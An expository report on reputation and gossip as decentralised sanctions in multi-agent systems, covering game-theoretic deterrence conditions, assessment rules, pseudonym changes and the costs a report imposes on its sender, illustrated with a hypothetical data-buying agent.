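# Reputation as a sanction among artificial agents: how reports of misconduct deter violations and what they cost the sender

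## What a reputational sanction is and who pays for it

A reputational sanction is a penalty an agent suffers because of what others hear about it. Someone learns that the agent has broken a rule and tells third parties, some of whom then stop dealing with it. The practice is old. *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017) compares eleventh-century Maghribi traders on the Mediterranean coast with buyers on internet auction sites, who also learn what the goods are worth only after paying. Designers of multi-agent systems, in which many autonomous programs deal with one another, have borrowed the idea because such systems often lack an authority that could police every exchange.

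Suppose a buying agent, a program that purchases data for a company, pays a selling agent $100 for 10,000 weather readings and receives 6,000, a loss of $40. (All the sums in this example are invented.) The buyer has three options. It can do nothing. It can punish the seller directly by cancelling a second order that is already under way, which would forfeit the buyer's $20 deposit and leave the seller with $60 of work that nobody else wants. Or it can warn other buyers.

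The seller has broken a norm, a rule of conduct that agents in a group expect one another to follow. A sanction is a consequence that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm. Enforcement is decentralised when the agents impose sanctions themselves, with no central authority. The warning is a report, a message to third parties that evaluates an agent's conduct. An informal report is called gossip. The cheated buyer is the report's sender, the other buyers are its receivers, and the seller is its target.

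The sender can word the warning in two ways. In a first-hand report, it states its own evaluation ("this seller cheated me") and takes responsibility for it. In a relayed report, it repeats what others supposedly think ("people say this seller cheats") without vouching for the truth. Giardini and colleagues call the content of a first-hand report "image" and reserve "reputation" for the content of a relayed one. In the wider, everyday sense, reputation is the evaluation of an agent that circulates in a group.

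The harm from the warning depends on its reach, *q*, which is the share of the target's future partners who have heard it and act on it. Suppose 40 buyers would have come to the seller, each bringing $10 of profit. If ten of them refuse because of the warning, *q* is 0.25 and the seller loses $100, more than it would have lost from the cancelled order. If two refuse, it loses $20. When many agents refuse to deal with the target, the sanction is called ostracism.

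Hearing a report is not enough to count towards *q*. Giardini and colleagues illustrate this with Repage, a software architecture that lets an agent manage what it hears about others. A buyer hears from an informant that a certain seller is very good, but it knows nothing about the informant, so it gives the message little weight. Six more agents then send their opinions of the informant, three good and three bad. The buyer finally makes a small, low-risk purchase to find out for itself. It would presumably give a warning from an unknown sender no more weight than it gave this praise.

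### Reputation among other sanctions

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) sorts sanctions along six dimensions: purpose (such as to punish, reward or incapacitate), issuer (a recognised authority or not), locus (whether the sender applies the sanction to itself or to someone else), mode (direct or indirect), polarity (negative or positive) and discernability (whether the target notices). Its worked example is an electricity market in which brokers and small producers let one another down. Four of the cases in that example also apply to the data buyer, and all four are negative sanctions meant to punish.

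| What the injured party does | Issuer | Locus | Mode | Discernability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the other party less | Informal | Self-directed | Indirect | Unnoticeable |
| Switches to another supplier | Informal | Other-directed | Direct | Noticeable |
| Takes legal action | Formal | Other-directed | Indirect | Noticeable |
| Spreads negative evaluations | Informal | Other-directed | Indirect | Unnoticeable |

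Cancelling the second order is the same kind of response as switching supplier. A lawsuit and a warning are similar in that both work through a third party, which is a regulator with recognised powers for the lawsuit and other customers for the warning.

Two other distinctions common in this literature are not separate dimensions of the typology. Cardoso and Oliveira, whose scheme Nardin and colleagues review, treat "material or social" as part of "direct or indirect": a fine takes resources at once, while a damaged reputation takes effect through later dealings. "Central or distributed" is closest to the issuer dimension but matches it only roughly, because one system can combine the two. On a site like eBay, a central operator computes a score from buyers' evaluations, but each later buyer decides alone whether to avoid the seller. In a fully distributed design, which Nardin and colleagues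 credit to Pinninck and co-workers, the agents monitor one another, share what they learn and ostracise repeat offenders.

A private warning is hard for the seller to detect. Nardin and colleagues point out that a sender may prefer this to avoid retaliation (harm that the target or its allies do to the sender because of a report). They also observe that a target cannot easily connect a sanction it cannot notice with the act that caused it. For example, a seller whose orders fall by a quarter may blame the season. A public review shows the seller which act led to the sanction and who reported it.

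### Who bears the cost of enforcement

The buyer has no obvious reason to punish the seller. Its $40 is gone whatever it does, and cancelling the order costs another $20. If the seller then behaves better, every later buyer benefits, including those who never paid to punish anyone. Benefiting from norm enforcement while leaving its cost to others is called second-order free-riding; the first-order free-rider is the cheat. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, cooperators who do not punish gradually displace those who do, and once punishers are scarce, the remaining cooperators are again easy to exploit.

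Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, model the problem as a game in which two players first choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each may then punish a defector, which lowers the defector's payoff by β and the punisher's by γ. A cooperator who meets a defector loses *r* either way, so its total is −*r* if it doesn't punish and −*r* − γ if it does. A cooperator who free-rides by not punishing is therefore ahead of one who punishes by γ at every such meeting.

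The size of γ therefore matters a good deal. In their simulations, players sit on a grid and copy neighbours who do better. With mutual cooperation worth 1 and both *r* and β at 0.2, cooperation died out when nobody could punish. With direct punishment, some cooperation survived until γ passed about 0.15. The model has no reputations, so it bears only on the burden of punishing, which reports may reduce. If warning 40 buyers costs the sender a fraction of a cent, the sender gains hardly anything by leaving the job to others. Giardini and Conte (2012) argue in *Gossip for social control in natural and artificial societies* that punishment burdens the punisher and so brings the second-order problem with it, while gossip lowers the burden of social control and works as well. Feinberg, Cheng and Willer (2012) take the same view in *Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment*.

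Part of the saving is a transfer of expense to the buyers. Each of the ten buyers that shun the seller has to shop elsewhere, perhaps for $3 more. They accept this because $3 is less than the $40 they might lose. Receivers therefore have a selfish reason to carry out the sanction, which is an advantage over direct punishment. The advantage disappears when there is nowhere else to shop. In the electricity example, the broker cannot drop the provider that failed it, because no other provider in the region can supply enough power. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the general difficulty that withdrawing from a free-rider prevents exploitation but also forfeits whatever cooperation would have earned.

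Somebody must also find out who did what. Indirect reciprocity, the practice of helping those who are known to have helped others, depends on constant monitoring and accurate judgement, and both tend to take a lot of resources. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, note that agents who avoid this work can cause indirect reciprocity to collapse. They propose giving such agents a bad image too, so that others reject them. In the data market, a buyer that consulted the warnings without helping to maintain them would itself get a bad name. Reports that take little effort to send therefore reduce the second-order problem, but some of it moves to record-keeping.

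### Protecting buyers and deterring sellers

When a receiver refuses to deal, it avoids a loss and the seller forfeits a profit. Avoiding the loss protects the receiver, while the prospect of forfeiting profit can deter the seller from cheating. Protection requires only that receivers believe the report and have another option. Deterrence requires that the seller foresee the lost business before it decides whether to cheat, and expect it to outweigh the gain. If a software fault cuts every file short, for example, a warning still protects each buyer that heeds it, but the threat of lost business can't prevent the fault because the seller never chose to cheat.

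Giardini and colleagues write that agents that spread news of cheats protect themselves, punish the cheats and "possibly" push them towards obeying the norm. Nardin and colleagues summarise a similar distinction in legal theory between incapacitation, which removes the chance to offend, and deterrence, which works through fear. A warning that leaves the seller with no orders incapacitates it, whether or not it also deters it. Deterrence can also be general, when other sellers see one seller lose its customers and fear the same result. Private warnings are poorly suited to general deterrence because the other sellers do not hear them.

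The two effects also differ in what they return to the sender. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* (2024), by Xinyue Pan, Vincent Hsiao, Dana Nau and Michele Gelfand, separated them in a simulation. *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* (2026), a research brief from the Stanford centre CDDRL, describes the set-up. Agents meet in pairs, and an agent that cooperates loses 1 while its partner gains 3. Each agent has a rule for when to cooperate, either gossips or does not, and revises its strategy over time. Under one possible rule, opportunism, an agent cooperates only with gossipers, to protect its own reputation.

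With both effects present, 90% of agents came to gossip and 78% to cooperate. The most common rule, followed by 57% of agents, was to cooperate only with partners who did not look easy to exploit. Another 18% were opportunists. When gossip spread information but gave nobody a reason to behave better towards gossipers, gossiping did not take hold, because gossipers spent time and energy helping others and got nothing back.

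That partly solves second-order free-riding, because the sender itself benefits from deterrence. A seller that knows a buyer writes reviews has reason to send it all 10,000 readings, and to send fewer to a buyer that keeps quiet. But the result depends on the strong assumption that opportunists can tell who gossips, and targets that can identify a sender could attack it instead of treating it well.

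### Why the sender's cost is relative

The same warning can cost the buyer very different amounts in two markets. In the first, the buyer will never need this seller again and the seller cannot trace the message, so the cost is close to zero, far below the $20 of the cancelled order. In the second, the seller is the buyer's only source of a live feed that its business depends on, and one of the receivers tells the seller who sent the warning. The seller cuts off the feed, which makes the warning by far the most expensive of the three options.

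The risk to the sender also depends on what it vouches for. A buyer that reports "This seller sent me 6,000 readings out of 10,000" makes a claim that others can check. If the missing readings turn up in the buyer's download folder, the seller has a grievance and the marketplace may penalise the buyer. Source responsibility is the extent to which a sender must answer for a report that proves false or harmful. Giardini and colleagues argue that passing on a reputation "can carry less responsibility" than passing on an image, because a reputation is an evaluation that belongs to no one in particular. A party that reports through Sybil identities, many accounts that pose as independent agents, may escape responsibility altogether.

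Much of the literature nevertheless treats the sender's cost as fixed and tiny. Wittek and Giardini (2023), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, describe the standard account, in which gossip is "virtually costless" and therefore highly effective against norm violators. They call this account incomplete and say that it often leads to wrong predictions. Giardini and Wittek (2019), in *Silence Is Golden. Six Reasons Inhibiting the Spread of Third-Party Gossip*, had already found little support for the claim that gossip is costless beyond a few dated field studies of recorded conversations. In one of them, people in British pubs spent 60 to 70% of their conversation on absent third parties. This is good evidence that gossip is common but weak evidence that it costs the sender little, because recordings leave out the remarks that people decided not to make.

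Giardini and Wittek's example is the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Many people knew of allegations against him for years before they became public. A target may retaliate, and a receiver may reveal who talked. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, accept that gossip is a low-cost punishment but say it is not "risk-free", because a target that identifies the gossiper may punish or ostracise them. The gossiper gives something up even without retaliation. Gelfand told Stanford University (2024) that gossiping takes considerable time and energy and gives away potentially valuable information. If the other buyers compete with the data buyer, its warning may save each of them the $40 it just lost.

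## Theory: when a bad reputation deters a violation

Theorists use the donation game to work out when the threat of lost business outweighs the gain from cheating. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount *c* to provide its partner, the recipient, with a larger benefit *b*. Giving counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. Everyone is better off if everyone gives, but each donor keeps *c* by refusing.

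Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a repeated version before running it with language models. Agents are paired at random each round and alternate between donor and recipient. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. A donor has a selfish reason to give only if its conduct changes how strangers treat it later.

Here γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. (In the model by Wen and colleagues, γ stood for the cost of punishing.) At γ = 0.9, a benefit of 4 in the next round is worth 3.6 now.

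Suppose that everyone sees all conduct, and that all donors give until the first refusal, after which nobody gives again. A donor that gives pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses gets 0 now and 0 ever after. Giving is at least as good when γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b.

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, any γ of at least 0.25 is enough. At γ = 0.9, the stream from giving is worth about 13.7, far more than the 1 saved by refusing, so the threat might still work even if most partners never heard of the offence.

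### When a report reaches only some partners

The extension to partial reach is this text's own working from the same payoffs, not a result of Zhu and colleagues. Let future partners refuse a known defector with probability *q*. The rest give as usual. An agent that always refuses then pays nothing as a donor and receives *b* with probability 1 − *q* whenever it is the recipient. Its stream is worth γ(1 − q)b / (1 − γ²), against (γb − c) / (1 − γ²) for an agent that always gives. Giving is at least as good when

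qγ ≥ c/b.

With *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and γ = 0.9, *q* must be at least 1/3.6, or about 28%. If the data seller in the earlier example faced these payoffs, refusals by ten of its 40 buyers would not deter it, but refusals by twelve would. The table gives the minimum *q* for other values.

| Benefit relative to cost (b/c) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 83% | no reach is enough |
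| 4 | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| 10 | 11% | 17% | 33% |

The calculation holds *q* constant however often the agent cheats. If every new offence led to a new report, *q* would rise and the agent would gain less from repeated cheating.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's rule for indirect reciprocity is *q* > c/b, where *q* is the probability of knowing another agent's reputation. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets out the payoffs behind it. In the donation game, two agents who refuse known defectors each earn b − c when they meet, while a defector who meets one of them earns (1 − q)b on average. The cooperating agents earn more when *q* exceeds c/b, which is 25% in the example. The gap between 25% and 28% comes from delay. Nowak and Sigmund's rule counts the gain and the loss in the same encounter, whereas here the defector saves *c* today and loses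 *b* a round later. The two conditions converge as γ approaches 1. Reach is also narrower than *q*, because it counts only partners that act on what they know.

### What agents can observe

Zhu and colleagues prove four propositions about the game. They look for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy at any point in the game, even after an agent has misbehaved.

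If all agents know which round is the last, defection in every round is the only equilibrium, even when all conduct is public. A donor in the last round gains nothing from a good reputation, so it refuses to give. Agents foresee this, so a good reputation is also worthless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A seller about to close its account permanently is in much the same position as the last-round donor.

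Zhu and colleagues prove that defection is also the only equilibrium in an endless game with private monitoring, where only the two partners see what the donor did. They assume that strategies respond only to public information. Since the partners never meet again, the act then cannot change how anyone treats the donor. Without that assumption, anonymous players can sustain cooperation through "contagion", as shown in work by Glenn Ellison that Friedman and Resnick (2001) cite in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. A cheated player starts cheating others, and defection spreads until it may eventually reach the culprit. But contagion sustains cooperation only if errors are extremely rare. Friedman and Resnick note that it fails in a population large enough for somebody to make a mistake in most rounds.

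With public monitoring, cooperation is possible when γ ≥ c/b, as derived above. The last proposition replaces public monitoring with public gossip, where only the recipient sees what the donor did and then broadcasts a message to everyone. If recipients tell the truth, the same condition is enough. A recipient has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, because its message about the donor does not affect how others treat it. If sending a message reduced its payoff even slightly, it would do better to stay silent.

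Both favourable results show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, with or without gossip. If every donor refuses regardless of the reports, a donor that gives loses *c* and gets nothing back, because the next donor ignores the praise it earned. A recipient that reports honestly changes nobody's behaviour. Defection also persists if all recipients send false messages, because donors then have no reason to read them.

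Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate how much more an agent with a good reputation earns in the long run than one with a bad reputation. When everyone defects, the difference is zero, so a bad report does not deter violations. When everyone gives to agents with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one, and a donor's reputation depends only on its latest act and the recipient's reputation, the difference is exactly *b*, the benefit of a gift to its recipient. In general, giving benefits the donor when the resulting increase in its chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the value of that reputation, exceeds *c*, the amount the donor gives up. Zhu and colleagues rely on experiments to determine whether language models reach the cooperative equilibrium.

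### Telling a just refusal from a violation

Agents punish a cheat by refusing to help it, so a group needs an assessment rule for judging refusals. The simplest is image scoring, proposed by Nowak and Sigmund, which rates a donor as good if it gives and bad if it refuses, whoever the recipient is. Under this rule, an agent that punishes a cheat damages its own reputation.

Zhu and colleagues' proof for public gossip has this problem. In it, donors refuse anyone with a reported defection, and recipients report every refusal as a defection. Suppose agent A has cheated and agent B is now its donor. If B refuses, as it is supposed to, A will truthfully report the refusal, and everybody will refuse B from then on. With the payoffs above, B keeps a stream worth 13.7 if it gives to A and gets 0 if it refuses, so B would rather give, and the threat against A is not credible. The proof does not cover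 this case. The problem goes away if the group excuses B, which it can do because the public log already shows A's bad record.

Mistakes also spread bad reputations under image scoring. If a donor means to give but fails, it loses its good reputation. An agent that then refuses to help the donor loses its own, and so does whoever refuses that agent. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

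Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched systematically for rules that can, and found eight, called the "leading eight". Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that the eight share. A good donor gives to good recipients and stays good by doing so. A donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good. A bad donor can become good again by giving to a good recipient. Some of the eight also depend on the donor's own previous reputation. The table compares image scoring with three rules that depend only on the act and the recipient; of these, Simple Standing and Stern Judging belong to the leading eight.

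| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Gives to a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

When errors are very rare, each of the leading eight is stable whenever *b* exceeds *c*. For Simple Standing and Stern Judging, Glynatsi and colleagues also derive an exact condition for any level of error:

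b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)]

Here μ is the chance that the group records the wrong verdict, μₑ the chance that a donor fails to give when it intends to, and ε the chance that a defection is mistaken for cooperation. If all three are 10%, the benefit must be more than 1.54 times the cost. If μ and μₑ are zero, the condition becomes 1 − ε > c/b. This is Nowak and Sigmund's rule with 1 − ε in place of *q*, so a violation that nobody recognises weakens deterrence as much as one that nobody hears about.

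The two rules have the same threshold, but an agent that departs from the rule loses more under Stern Judging. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest this may be why Stern Judging has done better in evolutionary simulations.

A softer version of image scoring forgives most refusals. Without errors, a donor who refuses gets a bad reputation with probability *c/b*, or one time in four when *c* is 1 and *b* is 4. Giving and refusing then have the same expected payoff, so other strategies can drift into the population.

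All these results assume that everyone applies the same rule. Xu, García and Handfield (2019), in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, let simulated agents choose their own rules. Each agent combined one of four ways of acting with one of 16 assessment rules, and agents copied others who earned more. Cooperating gave the recipient five times what the cooperator gave up. Cooperation reached at most 7% of the level achieved when a designer imposed the best rule, Stern Judging. In populations of more than 50, it reached about 3% of that level.

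The cause is the same indifference seen among Zhu and colleagues' recipients. An agent's rule for judging others hardly affects its own earnings, so a population that uses Stern Judging can drift to a worse rule without anyone losing by the change, and defectors then take over. When Xu and colleagues allowed only Stern Judging and Simple Standing, cooperation recovered to 85% of the best level. Adding image scoring as a third option cut it to 36%. The model assumes that new strategies appear rarely. It also makes reporting free, which should favour cooperation. The result suggests that a designer who leaves enforcement to the agents may still have to impose the rule by which they judge one another.

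### Private opinions and the gossip needed to align them

Agents that share a rule can still disagree about who has broken it. Suppose B refuses A because it has heard that A cheats. C has not heard this and still thinks well of A, so under Stern Judging it counts B's refusal as a violation. C then refuses B, and D, who thinks well of B, lowers its opinion of C. The condition qγ ≥ c/b does not account for this effect. Partners that have not heard a report fail to punish the violator, and they may also punish those who do. The 28% is therefore a lower bound, and it applies only if the group excuses agents that act on the report.

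Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculate how much gossip it takes to undo the damage that disagreement about reputations does to cooperation. Their population contains agents that always give, agents that always refuse (defectors), and discriminators, which give to those they consider good. Each agent judges each donor by one randomly chosen act, sometimes wrongly, and observers disagree because they see different acts. Under Stern Judging without gossip, a population of discriminators reaches a state where each agent looks good to half of the others and two observers agree only half the time, as they would by chance. Defectors then take over, however large the benefit of cooperation.

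Agents gossip between rounds of observation in one of two ways. In the first, each agent repeatedly picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the agent in question. The amount of gossip, τ, is the number of rounds of gossip divided by the size of the population. This form of gossip multiplies disagreement by e^(−τ). In the second, one randomly chosen agent is the source for everyone, and each agent consults it with probability *s*. This multiplies disagreement by 1 − *s*². The two forms are therefore equivalent when τ = −ln(1 − *s*²).

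Discriminators can hold out against defectors under Stern Judging only if τ exceeds a minimum τ*. Kawakatsu and colleagues' formula for it is long, but when errors are negligible it simplifies to

1 − e^(−τ*) = c / (2b).

The left side is the share of disagreement that gossip removes. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, gossip has to remove an eighth of the disagreement. The full formula gives the values below when observers misjudge 2% of acts and donors fail to give 2% of the gifts they intend.

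| b/c | Minimum τ | Share of disagreement removed | Equivalent chance of consulting a single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 56% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 29% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 6% | 24% |

More errors require more gossip. If both error rates rise to 10%, the minimum at b/c = 4 increases from 0.15 to 0.25.

These low minimums are misleading for two reasons. First, τ is relative to population size. In a group of 100, a τ of 0.15 means that each agent asks about 15 peers for their opinion of every other agent between observations. In a group of 1,000, it means about 150. A single source has the same effect at any population size if each agent consults it 37% of the time, so a shared record requires far less communication. Second, cooperation can be stable at the minimum without being common. Solving the model's equations at b/c = 4 shows that discriminators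 at the minimum consider only about 57% of one another good and refuse to help the rest. With τ = 1, equivalent to consulting the source 80% of the time, the figure rises to about 90%.

Messages can also change as they spread. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, agents sometimes pass on the opposite of what they heard. Random distortion raises the minimum amount of gossip needed to sustain cooperation, and it raises the benefit that cooperation must bring even with unlimited gossip. Small error rates matter because opinions are passed on many times. In a group of 100, the lowest noise level they study means that the chance of good turning into bad and the chance of bad turning into good add up to 0.5%.

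Distortion that tends to turn bad reports into good ones lowers the minimum, because agents come to agree that most of them are good. A slight bias in the other direction makes cooperation harder. But under Stern Judging with a lot of noise, a strong negative bias helps, because agents then agree on who is bad, and refusing to cooperate with bad agents counts as good under that rule. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, more negative bias always makes cooperation harder to sustain. These results don't show that slander is harmless, since every agent in the model has the same bias and none lies about particular rivals.

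### Violators that discard a bad name

Even a group that agrees perfectly cannot sanction a violator it no longer recognises. Friedman and Resnick retell a press report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out and drove her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and later other groups, with new stories. On the internet, people can easily escape a bad reputation by taking a new name.

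In one model, random pairs of players decide whether to cooperate, and everyone can look up the past conduct of every name. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector that meets a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. In each round, new players replace a share α of the existing ones. If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If names are free, a player can defect, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

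Established players can deter cheating by defecting against newcomers part of the time. Newcomers put up with this until they have a record, and a cheat that changes its name has to go through it again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". In theory, the group could also deter cheating by having everybody defect from then on after any defection, but this is less robust because a single slip or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

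The same reasoning applies to the donation game (this is again the report's own derivation). A defector that always returns under a fresh name escapes every report, so *q* no longer matters. The chance of being refused as a newcomer can still deter it, but that chance must also be at least c/(γb). Donors must therefore refuse at least 28% of unknown recipients, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

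Honest newcomers bear this cost, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement avoids it. In a large population where mistakes are rare but happen somewhere in nearly every round, the highest average payoff that any equilibrium can sustain is close to

1 − α / (2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leaves each round, this is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Over a typical stay of ten rounds, each player loses about half of what one round of cooperation is worth. The average loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, against whom established players defect in about 58% of encounters. With faster turnover, more of the population is subject to dues at any moment, so the average loss grows. Dues also exist outside the model. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who ship at once to established buyers but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear.

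An entry fee would let everyone trust newcomers from the start, but it has to be high enough to deter the players who care least about money. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. Cheating once gains a player about 1 unit, so the fee would have to be about 100 to deter the rich. A poor player earns only about 10 over a whole stay, so they would not join.

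Their preferred remedy is for an intermediary to check each person's identity and certify only one pseudonym per person for each community. A blind signature, a cryptographic technique, keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. Players can still use ordinary names, but others treat those who do as cheats, so in equilibrium everyone uses certified ones. Full cooperation becomes possible again, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment when they join. The scheme works only if the intermediary can tell whether two requests come from the same person, because a party that could obtain several certified names could still discard one with a bad reputation.

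## Theory: what a report costs its sender

The recipients in Zhu and colleagues' model have no reason to stay silent, because a message costs them nothing. Outside the model, a sender has to write the message, risks retaliation from the target, and may face a penalty if others decide that the report was wrong. Together these give an expected cost of

k + pᵢ × pᵣ × L + pₑ × P.

Here *k* is the effort of reporting, pᵢ is the chance that the target identifies the sender, pᵣ is the chance that it then retaliates, and *L* is the sender's loss if it does. The chance that others find the report wrong is pₑ, and *P* is the penalty if they do. This breakdown is specific to this text, and the figures that follow are hypothetical. The unit for *k*, *L* and *P* is what a donor gives up in one act of help in the donation game.

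Let *k* be 0.1, pᵣ 0.3, *L* 5, pₑ 0.05 and *P* 4. If the cheated data buyer signs a first-hand report, the seller knows who sent it, and the cost is 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.8. If the buyer instead writes "people say this seller cheats", without vouching for the claim, and the seller has a one in ten chance of tracing the message, the cost falls to 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, about a seventh as much.

The same detail in a report can change more than one part. If a customer received 6,000 readings out of 10,000, quoting those figures lets others check the complaint, which lowers pₑ. If the figures match only one customer, the seller can also identify who complained, which raises pᵢ.

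### Conte and Paolucci's theory

In their 2002 book *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci worked out an explanation of why a change of wording should relieve the sender of responsibility. According to Squazzoni's review of the book, game theorists had concentrated on the agent that has a reputation, while Conte and Paolucci studied the agents that give it one.

The theory has four roles, which Giardini and colleagues set out in detail. An evaluator forms an opinion of a target, a beneficiary gains when the target behaves well, and a gossiper passes the evaluation on. One agent can fill several roles. Under the norm against murder, everybody is an evaluator, a beneficiary and a target. With children's television, different groups fill these roles. Children benefit from good programmes, the adults who look after them are the evaluators, and writers and broadcasters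 are the targets. In the data market, the cheated buyer is an evaluator and the seller is the target. A buyer that has never dealt with the seller but repeats what it heard is a gossiper but not an evaluator.

A gossiper can repeat a claim without believing it. An image is a belief about the target, whereas a reputation is a belief about what others say of the target. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) places two further steps between image and reputation. The examples and the last column here apply its definitions to the data market.

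| Kind of evaluation | Example | Whom a doubter can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Image | "This seller cheats" | The speaker |
| Shared evaluation | "A, B and C think this seller cheats" | A, B and C, about the seller |
| Shared voice | "A, B and C say there is talk that this seller cheats" | A, B and C, but only about the talk |
| Reputation | "People say this seller cheats" | Nobody in particular |

"This seller cheated me" is false if the seller delivered everything, whereas "people say this seller cheats" is false only if nobody says so. A sender can therefore repeat the rumour truthfully while thinking the seller honest. Sabater and colleagues give the example "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater". If the rumour turns out to be unfounded, the sender has still said nothing untrue, because it claimed only that the rumour existed. By repeating the rumour, it also helped to make that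 claim true.

An agent decides separately whether to believe an evaluation and whether to pass it on, so a bad reputation can spread through a group even when most members think it undeserved. Giardini and colleagues suggest that agents may spread it anyway because sharing news marks them as part of the group. Sabater and colleagues point out that someone who wants to deceive others about a target does best to present the lie as a rumour.

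Quattrociocchi and Conte (2011) argue in *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* that agents who can share only images expect retaliation, so less information circulates. When agents can also share reputations, retaliation falls and more information circulates, though less of it is certain. Sabater and colleagues go further, arguing that if agents passed on only what they believed, they would soon stop exchanging evaluations.

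The theory is more convincing about what a sender has committed itself to than about how the target will react. If a buyer spreads a rumour but vouches only for its existence, a seller that loses a quarter of its customers as a result may still react as if the buyer had said the rumour was true.

### Anonymity, non-commitment and immunity

The rumour in the opening example differs from the other report in two ways. The seller rarely learns who spread it, and the sender does not vouch for it. Gossip often has both features, but a sender can vouch for a report while staying anonymous, or be known without vouching for it. Whether the sender is safe from retaliation is a separate question. The table applies the same hypothetical figures to each case.

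| Report | Effort | Retaliation | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, first-hand | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Signed, relayed (non-commitment only) | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| First-hand, traced by the target one time in ten, sender known to the marketplace (anonymity towards the target only) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Signed, first-hand, target unable to retaliate (immunity only) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
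| Relayed, traced one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |

Non-commitment alone reduces the sender's cost very little here, because it removes the penalty but leaves the risk of retaliation unchanged. If sellers were more forgiving of people who only repeat a rumour, as Quattrociocchi and Conte expect, the cost would fall further. With pᵣ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, for example, a signed rumour would cost the sender 0.6.

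Reposting on social media is a common case of non-commitment without anonymity. The user's name is on the repost, but the user can deny having endorsed the content. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) gives the example of Donald Trump, who retweeted made-up crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account and, when challenged, answered, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me."

The reverse case is an unsigned post such as "this seller cheated me." Its author makes a full first-hand claim, but nobody can hold the author responsible for it, so full anonymity also removes the penalty, however firm the claim is. The table therefore specifies that the marketplace knows who sent the report.

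Pseudonymous senders fall between named and anonymous ones. Marsili notes that a pseudonymous account can build a record on a platform, which its owner has a reason to protect, but that its falsehoods need not damage the owner's name elsewhere. The sender can therefore lose no more than the account's reputation. A new account has almost no reputation to lose, so the problem of easily obtained new names in Friedman and Resnick's model also applies to senders.

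A buyer's immunity from retaliation depends on its relationship with the seller. A buyer can complain openly at little risk if it will never need the seller again or if it is too large a customer for the seller to lose. A buyer that hides its name may still face retaliation, because the seller may guess who complained from the details. The seller may also guess wrongly and retaliate against a buyer that said nothing.

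### The trade-off between cheap and credible reports

Whatever lowers the cost of a true report tends to lower the cost of a false one too. Suppose a rival seller invents the complaint, and others judge it false half the time, compared with one time in 20 for the honest buyer's report. Signing the false accusation costs the rival 0.1 + 1.5 + 2 = 3.6, twice what signing a true one costs the honest buyer. Spreading it as a rumour costs the rival 0.25, the same as it costs the buyer. If driving away the seller's customers were worth 2 to the rival, it would start the rumour but not sign the accusation.

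Marsili's analysis draws on costly signalling theory, which biologists developed to explain why animals do not bluff more often. Some sparrows have plumage badges that signal their ability to win fights, and other birds harass or exclude a sparrow whose badge proves misleading. Because bluffers are punished, the badge is worth believing. If spreading a rumour is no worse for a liar than for an honest sender, the rumour offers no such assurance, and receivers should give it less weight. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, some users who want to be believed therefore give up their anonymity, for example by posting a photograph of themselves with the date and time.

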